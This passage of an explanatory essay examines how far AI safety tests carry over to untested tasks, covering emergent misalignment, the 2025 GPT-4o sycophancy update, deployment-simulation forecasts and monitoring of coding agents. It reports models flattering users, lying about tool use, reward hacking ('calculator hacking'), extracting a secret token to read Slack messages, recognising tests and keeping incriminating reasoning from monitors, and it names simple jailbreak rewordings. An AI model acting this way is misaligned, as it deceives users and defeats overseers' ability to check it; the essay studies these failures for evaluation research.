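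A fairly modest assumption is enough to restore a bound. If no task is more than *c* times as common in use as in the test, so that *P*(*x*) ≤ *c* · *Q*(*x*) for every *x*, then

E<sub>*P*</sub>[*h*] ≤ *c* · E<sub>*Q*</sub>[*h*]

With *c* = 10, the ten-day bound of 0.1% becomes 1%. This adjustment covers tasks that the test under-represents. For tasks missing from the test pool, no finite *c* is large enough, so the bound doesn't apply. Confidence about those tasks has to come from evidence that the model behaves similarly on different kinds of task.

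### How far test prompts are from real ones

Kaur also measured how different test prompts are from everyday ones. The test prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, and the everyday ones were 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. One similarity score was based on shared words, with more weight on unusual ones, and the other on a neural network's representation of each sentence. On the first score, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. On the second, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055. The benchmark prompts were therefore 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the real queries.

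This finding is weaker than it looks. Harmful requests naturally resemble one another more than they resemble questions about homework, and a set of prompts about gardening would probably show the same pattern. Kaur also points out that LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use. The benchmarks could be far from that and still close to what real attackers send, which is what their designers were aiming for. Nobody can check this at present, because as far as Kaur knows there is no large public collection of real attacks. The measurements do show that a good score on these two benchmarks is poor evidence about everyday use. (Testers can get closer to everyday use by replaying real conversations, a method called deployment simulation.)

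### The case for carry-over

A language model uses the same weights for different tasks, such as writing a sonnet and writing a database query. Developers train habits such as honesty on many kinds of examples, hoping these habits will apply generally. If the training works, a model that is honest in the situations testers tried should tend to be honest in others.

The best statistical evidence that safety carries over to untested tasks comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026). Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including flattery, privacy protection and long-term sabotage, and had another model grade the responses from 1 to 5. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the rest. Of the correlations between pairs of behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and the average was 0.54. A single factor accounted for 60.2%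 of the variation, and the next for only 7.8%. This resembles the general factor found in human intelligence tests. Petrova and Burden suggest that a model's overall score might predict how it does on untested behaviours, but they did not check this.

One reason for caution is that the study has fewer models than behaviours, which makes the factor analysis unstable. The general factor also had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of the models' capabilities, so about half of it may reflect how capable the models are. Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that the behaviours may correlate only because developers train for all of them at once. This possibility weakens the case for carry-over the most, because developers may well not have trained for a behaviour that testers didn't think to check.

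A correlation across models is also more useful for choosing between models than for estimating how often one of them will fail. Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first overall but scored 4.88 on safety and 4.03 on robustness to attack. Self-preservation scores barely correlated with the general factor.

Other comparisons find much less agreement between tests. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran 18 models on three benchmarks for the safety of agents. One asks a model to spot unsafe conduct in records of an agent's work, another tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in what it reads, and the last, AgentHarm, tests whether it carries out harmful jobs. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, got the best score on AgentHarm and the worst for recognising harmless records as harmless. (AgentHarm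 scores a model by how much of the harmful job it completes, so an incompetent agent can look safe.)

Scores on closely related tests were more strongly correlated. AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, and their scores had a correlation of 0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with weak correlations among many of the safety benchmarks it examined and clear ones among the three that test jailbreaks.

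Petrova and Burden used one conversational format and one grader throughout, which probably raised their correlations, while Wang and colleagues compared tests that demand quite different things. Both samples are small. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between two of their benchmarks in an early comparison of seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. On present evidence, it seems reasonable to expect a good result to carry over to behaviours closely related to the tested one, and much less to distantly related ones.

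### Predicting success on new tasks

Researchers have made more progress in predicting whether a model can do a new task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for rating questions, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences a question requires, or how unusual it is. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a simple program to predict from these ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly.

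They scored the predictions by pairing a question the model got right with one it got wrong and measuring how often the program had given the first a higher chance of success. Guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had not seen in training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks it had not seen. Its probabilities remained fairly accurate, with an average error of about 0.04 even on new benchmarks. A much larger predictor that read the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but its score dropped sharply on new benchmarks.

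This makes the second premise checkable. Two tasks resemble each other "in what matters" if they make similar demands, even if they share no subject matter. Zhou and colleagues think accuracy fell on new benchmarks mainly because their questions missed some combinations of demands and were rarely hard enough for the best models. They expect better coverage to eliminate the drop, which is plausible but untested. Accuracy fell most for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also reports that a statistical model built on distinct capabilities predicted performance on unfamiliar tasks better than an earlier method based on trends across models.

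All of these predictions are about whether a system answers correctly. Zhou and colleagues say others could extend the scales to traits that affect safety, but did not do so themselves.

### Small changes to a task

Even a slight variation on a tested task can change the result. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that researchers at Google built around this problem. It has 544 prompts in families of four close variants, all meant to be easy for people. One prompt includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the task is to count those at the front that have no steam rising from them.

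The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues counted a success only if a model was right consistently, across repeated attempts and the variants in a family. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they did not lack the ability. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less on visual tasks than on text.

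Some of the fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent attempts will get all four right only about 89% of the time. The benchmark also started from prompts that at least one of five recent models had got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on easy questions in general. The result is still a reason not to give a model a routine job and stop checking it, even though a score of 97% on single tries might seem to justify doing so.

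Refusals seem to be more fragile than abilities. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) describes experiments that changed the form of requests but kept their meaning. In larger open models, the changes moved usefulness scores by at most four percentage points on any of three benchmarks, but safety failures rose substantially. The pattern also appeared with other sets of harmful requests and in multi-turn conversations. Attackers already use simple rewordings, such as putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play.

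Kaur calls the refusal of particular wordings "behavioral safety" and the avoidance of the harm itself "structural safety". A good benchmark score is evidence of structural safety only if the model also refuses reworded requests and new types of attack. *aiXamine* (2026), which compares models across 215 categories, likens current safety training to overfitting, where a system fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. In its tests of safety alignment, the gap between a model's best and worst category averaged 16.8 points.

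If a model's abilities carry over to new tasks but its refusals don't, it is most likely to do harm on untested tasks, where it has the ability and may not refuse. This matters more for deliberate misuse than for accidents, because attackers, unlike ordinary users, have a reason to search for wordings that get past refusals.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour elsewhere

Developers keep adjusting their models, and even a narrow change can make a model unsafe on unrelated tasks, so a change in one area may require testing in others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (gave it further training on a small set of examples) to write insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional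 misalignment* (2026). This effect is now called emergent misalignment. In an experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning an open model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

Emergent misalignment partly supports the idea that safety on tested tasks carries over to untested ones. If teaching a model one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, gives it many others, its dispositions must be connected, so good behaviour on some tasks should be a sign of good behaviour on others. On this view, a varied sample of questions would reveal the problem even if the testers didn't know that the training data contained insecure code.

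Dubiński and colleagues tested three proposed remedies for emergent misalignment and found that safety on tested tasks can fail to carry over to untested ones. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment, such as how to make a quick buck. When the researchers asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of answers were misaligned. When the user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were.

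The effect was stronger with code. The researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when they instructed the model to format its answers as Python, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Training the model on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code did not remove the problem. The third remedy, which presents the bad behaviour during training as something the user asked for or allows, did not remove it either, and harmless instructions with a similar form could set off the misalignment.

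As Dubiński and colleagues say, these are small, artificial experiments in which the researchers planted the bad data themselves. The triggers also resembled the training data, so a developer who knew what was in the data would know where to look. An outside evaluator with a week to test and no access to the data would not, and developers may not either, because real training sets are so large.

Later work suggests that the usual tests for emergent misalignment are too narrow. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. Many studies have used a small set of questions and reported a single overall rate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, instead used 3,202 test items on eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out items from the same subject area as the training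 data. They applied the test to eight models and 13 training sets, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways. Each model was trained only once on each set, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Fine-tuned models are hard to judge on ordinary safety tests too. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares 13 open models on five benchmarks of harmful requests. The safest and least safe models kept their places whichever benchmark and scoring method the researchers used, but the fine-tuned models changed rank a good deal. A company that fine-tunes a well-tested model for its own customers should therefore not assume that the original test results still apply.

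### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest real case of safety on tested tasks failing to carry over to untested ones is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company tested and why it released the update anyway.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal to the training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

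Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran it on standard sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Staff who know the models well spent time talking to it. Finally, a small number of users tried it in a comparison with the existing model and seemed to like it.

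Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their worry was mostly about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The company chose to rely on its good test results over a few testers' unease.

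OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The first premise of the argument at the start of this section was roughly true, since the model did well on what OpenAI tested. The second premise did not hold, because a model can be good at mathematics and refuse to help criminals, and still tell a user that a terrible plan is brilliant.

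In the trial with real users, people brought their own tasks, so the test distribution *Q* was presumably close to the real distribution *P*, and Kaur's problem hardly arose. The trial still missed the failure because it measured whether people liked the responses, and people often like flattery. A test can therefore include a task without testing for the relevant kind of failure. More users or a longer trial would not have helped much if OpenAI had kept measuring the same thing.

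OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to the release process, treat problems such as deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to expert testers' impressions. These changes are sensible. The sycophancy tests address a failure OpenAI now knows about, and of the three changes, giving more weight to testers' impressions has the best chance of catching unknown ones. We can't infer from this case how often untested behaviours go wrong, because companies have no reason to publish long accounts of updates that caused no trouble.

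### Three assumptions behind a reassuring result

Shortly before this episode, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) set out what evaluators must assume when they infer from a test that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. They must assume that they have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, that their proxy tasks (safer or simpler substitutes for the dangerous ones) are valid, and that they have brought out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to make developers state and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

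Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could perhaps justify the assumptions for misuse by people, where evaluators only need to be better than the attackers at finding threats and getting results from the model. Evaluators can gain an advantage by using a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify the assumptions for AI systems that cause harm on their own initiative, because such a system might find methods that no human would think of.

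Later evidence has mostly weakened the assumption that the list of threats is complete. OpenAI's release tests did not cover sycophancy, even though it was a known problem and the company's published guidelines discouraged it. If a well-funded company can omit a danger it has already discussed, it will also omit dangers nobody has imagined, such as emergent misalignment before 2025. However, Barnett and Thiergart were writing about catastrophic risks, and OpenAI says it tests for the ones it knows about much more thoroughly than it tested for sycophancy.

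The evidence on proxy tasks is more mixed. A proxy is valid in Barnett and Thiergart's sense only if a model that fails it is also unable to do the dangerous task. Zhou and colleagues give some support for using proxies, since they show that a task's demands predict success fairly well even on new material. But current models are very uneven. Kelly and colleagues tested models that can do advanced mathematics but still miscount coffee mugs, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems fail at some seemingly simple tasks while excelling at difficult ones. A proxy that seems easier than the real task to a human expert may therefore not be easier for the model. Evaluators would do better to choose proxies by measuring their demands than by intuition.

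When Barnett and Thiergart wrote, there was already reason to doubt that tests adequately elicited what models could do. Their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), cites a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type. With better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them given several. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

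Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests do not provide strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. This conclusion is slightly too strong for misuse, because if a red team with well-measured success rates fails to elicit an ability, that is real evidence that the model lacks it, at least in the hands of attackers of similar skill. The conclusion is better supported for a system acting on its own, since a red team can measure how well its own methods work but not how they compare with methods that only the system would find.

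## Forecasting behaviour on unlisted tasks by replaying real conversations

Barnett and Thiergart's first assumption, that evaluators have thought of every way a model could do harm, would matter less if evaluators didn't have to invent the test cases. OpenAI has tried taking test cases from real use through deployment simulation, in which researchers replay recent conversations using a new model before its release and count what goes wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with how the models later behaved in ChatGPT.

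### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose people are using model *Y*, and its developer is about to release model *X*.

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with *Y*. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. *X* writes the next reply, in a setting made as much like the real product as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
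4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix a grading procedure for each, and count. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. If the developer releases *X*, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with it and compare the two rates.

In Kaur's terms, replaying real conversations makes the test distribution *Q* a sample of real use *P*, or of *P* as it was some weeks earlier, so nobody has to list the tasks. If one conversation in 500 is about tax returns, about one replay in 500 will be too, whether or not anyone at the company has thought about tax. Williams and colleagues argue that covering the range of tasks then depends on running enough replays and having an audit sensitive enough to notice what goes wrong in them. Running more replays takes only computing power, but making the audit sensitive is harder, because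 a subtly false answer to a replayed tax question is useful only if a grader catches the error.

The last step is unusual in safety testing, where testers seldom compare a benchmark score with anything that happens later. A forecast of 20 failures per 100,000 replies can be checked against the later failure rate and found to be wrong.

### The GPT-5 study

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after automatically removing identifying details. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" (reasoning) versions. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking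 graded only the final reply in each conversation.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their predictions and scoring rules in advance, first on March 6, 2026. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the main forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before release. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the two methods they compared with their own, and the corrections made both methods look better.

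One competing forecast came from the hard-prompt test that OpenAI normally reports in its system cards, made up of real conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. The other forecast was that the new model would fail as often as the previous one.

### What the forecasts got right

To predict whether a failure would become more or less common, the researchers compared its simulated rates for the old and new models. The hard-prompt test covers nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard-prompt test did so in seven (54%). When the other categories are included, simulation was right 84% of the time.

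The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* gives the 92% without mentioning that it covers only the larger changes. Over all 27 cases, simulation was right in 20 and the hard-prompt test in 16. Three of the hard-prompt test's six misses among the larger changes were for extremist content, where it found no failures in either the old or the new model and so predicted no direction. Without those three cases, simulation was right in nine of ten and the hard-prompt test in seven of ten, so simulation still looks better, but on very few cases.

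Simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so the forecast might be 15 per 100,000 when the real rate was 10. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91.

A correlation that high is easy to achieve because some of these failures are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate well with the true rates. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates unchanged.

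### Compared with assuming nothing changes

The table gives failures per 100,000 replies for eight of the 20 categories. In the first four rows, the forecast was closer to the real GPT-5.4 rate than the old GPT-5.2 rate was, and in the last four the old rate was closer.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
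| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The registered scoring rule measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true. If *K* of *N* real replies show a failure and the forecast rate was *p*, the score is

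−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and lower is better. The researchers had predicted that simulation would beat the previous model's rates on the average of this score. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, and the test gave no support to the prediction (p = 0.66). Two categories did most of the damage, fabricated facts and calculator hacking. With so few categories deciding the average, this isn't good evidence that simulation is worse either.

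Simulation also did better in six of nine categories than rates estimated from the hard prompts (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they corrected the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

They defend the method by pointing out that it beat the old rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the nine that changed less. Developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody can identify those 11 categories before release, because the real outcomes define them. Selecting cases where the old rate was badly off also favours any alternative to it. When the simulation predicts a change, a developer still has to decide whether to believe it. The simulation predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which was almost exactly right, but it also predicted a large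 fall in calculator hacking, which instead rose threefold.

The old rates predict well mainly because successive models in this series behave similarly. They can't predict a failure that the previous model didn't have.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced such a failure. It sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and class it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to do whatever scores well in training instead of what its developers wanted. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across these releases.

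The researchers' automated audit found calculator hacking in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about the behaviour before the public did, without a test written for it. This is the best evidence that replaying conversations can reveal unlisted failures. But it is a single case, discovered in hindsight, of a fairly common behaviour, and the paper treats it as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

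Calculator hacking was already on the list for GPT-5.4, yet it got the simulation's worst forecast. The real rate was about 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form. Before release, nothing marked this forecast as worse than those for the other 19 categories.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the researchers collected them. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these two causes by replaying conversations from its real deployment with the same model. Any difference between the replayed and real rates then had to come from the setting. They also compared this replay with the original forecast, in which GPT-5.4 had replayed GPT-5.2's conversations.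 The model and setting were the same in both, so that difference measured the effect of using older conversations.

The setting accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect setting, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel each other, so luck may contribute to an accurate forecast.

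This is encouraging for the method, since engineers can improve a simulation but can't stop people from changing what they ask. Still, the study's conversations came from two consecutive releases in a single series, a few months apart. Williams and colleagues caution that the results are not evidence about a sudden jump in what models can do.

More recent conversations would probably improve the forecasts. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period to cover seasonal variation, but later found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. ChatGPT's standing instructions changed during those weeks, which makes this comparison hard to interpret.

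### What replays leave out

Replays can't measure very rare failures. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and their audit of 700,000 real conversations found none. That threshold is nearly seven times the 3/*n* bound for a sample of this size, because they assumed the audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only after ten appearances, and they allowed for up to ten unknown behaviours. If people use a model ten million times a day, a failure just under the threshold would happen almost 300 times a day. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI therefore presents simulation as a complement to red teaming and other targeted tests.

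The ChatGPT study also left out business accounts, traffic through OpenAI's programming interface, the coding product Codex, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The forecasts may hold in these cases, such as when a law firm feeds contracts to the model through its own software, but the study didn't measure their accuracy there.

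People also find new uses for a more capable model, and earlier conversations don't contain them. If *Y* can't run a company's accounts, few people will have asked it to, so the sample contains almost no evidence of how *X* would do the job. Running more replays doesn't help. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some "unknown unknowns" emerge only when models are exposed to the full range of real use, and proposes looking for them afterwards in users' responses.

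Each replay also stops after one reply. The old model wrote the earlier replies, so there is little chance to see a new model gradually make a user dependent or lead a long task off course. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with several turns, but they report few details.

The graders are a less obvious weakness. Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but a failure they can't recognise will be missing from both the forecast and the "actual" rate, so the two will still agree. For example, the category for fabricated facts covers statements that the model presents as true after indicating in its written reasoning that they aren't. If a model stopped indicating this in its reasoning, both rates would fall even though the model was no more honest.

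### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has its users' private conversations. To see how well outsiders could forecast without them, OpenAI's researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to publication in return for free access to older ChatGPT models.

Replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations gave forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. The replays correctly picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years out of date, but not accurate enough to choose reliably between similar models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that the replays also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator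 hacking at close to the real rate, so an outside group with no access to private data might have found it.

Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than in the other categories. This makes sense given that about two-thirds of the conversations sampled from WildChat had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

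Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

A public set of conversations also lets people compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Ordinary lapses may predict dangerous ones, as Petrova and Burden's general factor would suggest, or they may account for much of Petri's overall score. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also note that an OpenAI judge might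 favour OpenAI models. A different OpenAI model gave nearly the same ranking, but it could share that bias.

### Use in release decisions

OpenAI first tried the method in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), using the estimates mainly to check whether behaviour would get worse. The card concludes that the release was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in disallowed or misaligned behaviour, especially in the most concerning categories. Once the model was in use, lying about tools and calculator hacking both roughly tripled but stayed rare, so whether the conclusion was correct depends on what counts as "very significant".

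Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the method's weaknesses more openly, calling it "still experimental" and warning of sometimes significant biases. One of its estimates was that 0.056% of the model's replies would break the harassment policy before any other safeguard acted.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI changed its method by simulating both the new model and GPT-5.5 on the same conversations and forecasting the difference between them, so that any bias affecting both simulations equally would cancel out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of about 40% in harmful mental-health responses. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the simulated rates were within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones at the median, which suggests that the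 simulation had improved.

In the same card, OpenAI acknowledges that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the method too much. Checking forecasts after release distinguishes this method from other tests, but the checks had already lapsed by the second system card that used replays. OpenAI says it will prioritise making them possible in future. Until it checks its forecasts regularly, the GPT-5.4 study remains the main evidence of their accuracy.

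### Replaying agents' work

Agents are harder to replay. A coding job can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and web services, and researchers can't restore all of these to their original state. They also can't safely let an unreleased model work on live systems, because it might do the damage they are trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues have a second language model make up the result of each tool call. They tried this on about 120,000 coding jobs by OpenAI staff. The simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. To check realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same job and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of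 the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would produce. However, GPT-5.4 was also the simulator, and a stronger model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 can't.

OpenAI used this approach before releasing GPT-5.5 and found the model slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, nearly always in minor ways. Its monitor rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 4. The rate of severity 3 problems, such as deleting cloud data without asking, was 0.01% for both models.

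The GPT-5.5 card also reports an experiment on whether a monitor detects kinds of failure that its instructions don't describe. OpenAI took real cases that its monitor had rated at severity 3, removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, and ran it on them again. The monitor still rated 95% of the cases at severity 2 or above, but fewer than half at severity 3. Human reviewers mainly looked at cases rated 3 or 4, so they would more likely than not have missed a serious failure of a new kind. OpenAI said it was building further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

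To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%), a difference too large to attribute to chance. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. In one replay, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI describes the results as a signal about risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety for customers, who use the model differently.

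The improvement may also be smaller than the drop in flags suggests. The monitor judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

In the ChatGPT study, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, while it recognised at least 98.9% of the traditional tests. In the coding replays, however, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. When tasks where either model showed such awareness were excluded, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model's suspicion can be detected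 this way only if the model puts it into words.

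## How a brief test can misjudge even the tasks it covers

Statistical conclusions from clean results depend on testers knowing whether the model succeeded in each trial and what its success or failure means. In a short test, they often don't know. They may give the model too little time or poor tools, so that it fails at something it can do, or give it credit for work it didn't really do. The model may also behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Extra time fixes some of these errors much better than others.

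### Too little effort to bring out an ability

An agent's score depends partly on how much work the testers let it do, which they usually limit with a budget of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an AISI experiment on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator with a budget of only 10 million tokens would have reported that the same model was a weaker attacker on the same network.

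Such a score is a lower limit on ability. Let *s*(*b*, *h*) be the success rate with budget *b* and surrounding software *h*. Then

max *s*(*b*, *h*) over the combinations testers tried ≤ max *s*(*b*, *h*) over the combinations users can afford

as long as users can afford whatever the testers tried. The test measures the left side, but the right side matters for safety, because attackers choose their own budget and software. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the testers have not reached the maximum. A score that has levelled off is better evidence, though only for the software they used.

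The software around a model, which OpenAI calls the "harness", includes the prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying failed steps. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that kept the relevant facts as a job grew longer. In the playbook, OpenAI adds that a model may finish a long job in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed actions, yet never finish it in a simpler one. A test score can therefore go out of date without any change to the model, for example if a customer builds a better harness six months after release.

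A low success rate is not always reassuring either. Suppose an attack costs $200 per attempt and works 2% of the time. A test of 20 attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of producing no successes. An attacker who kept trying would pay $10,000 per success on average, far less than the exploit market pays for one serious unpublished software flaw. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate, so readers can compare it with what a plausible attacker could spend.

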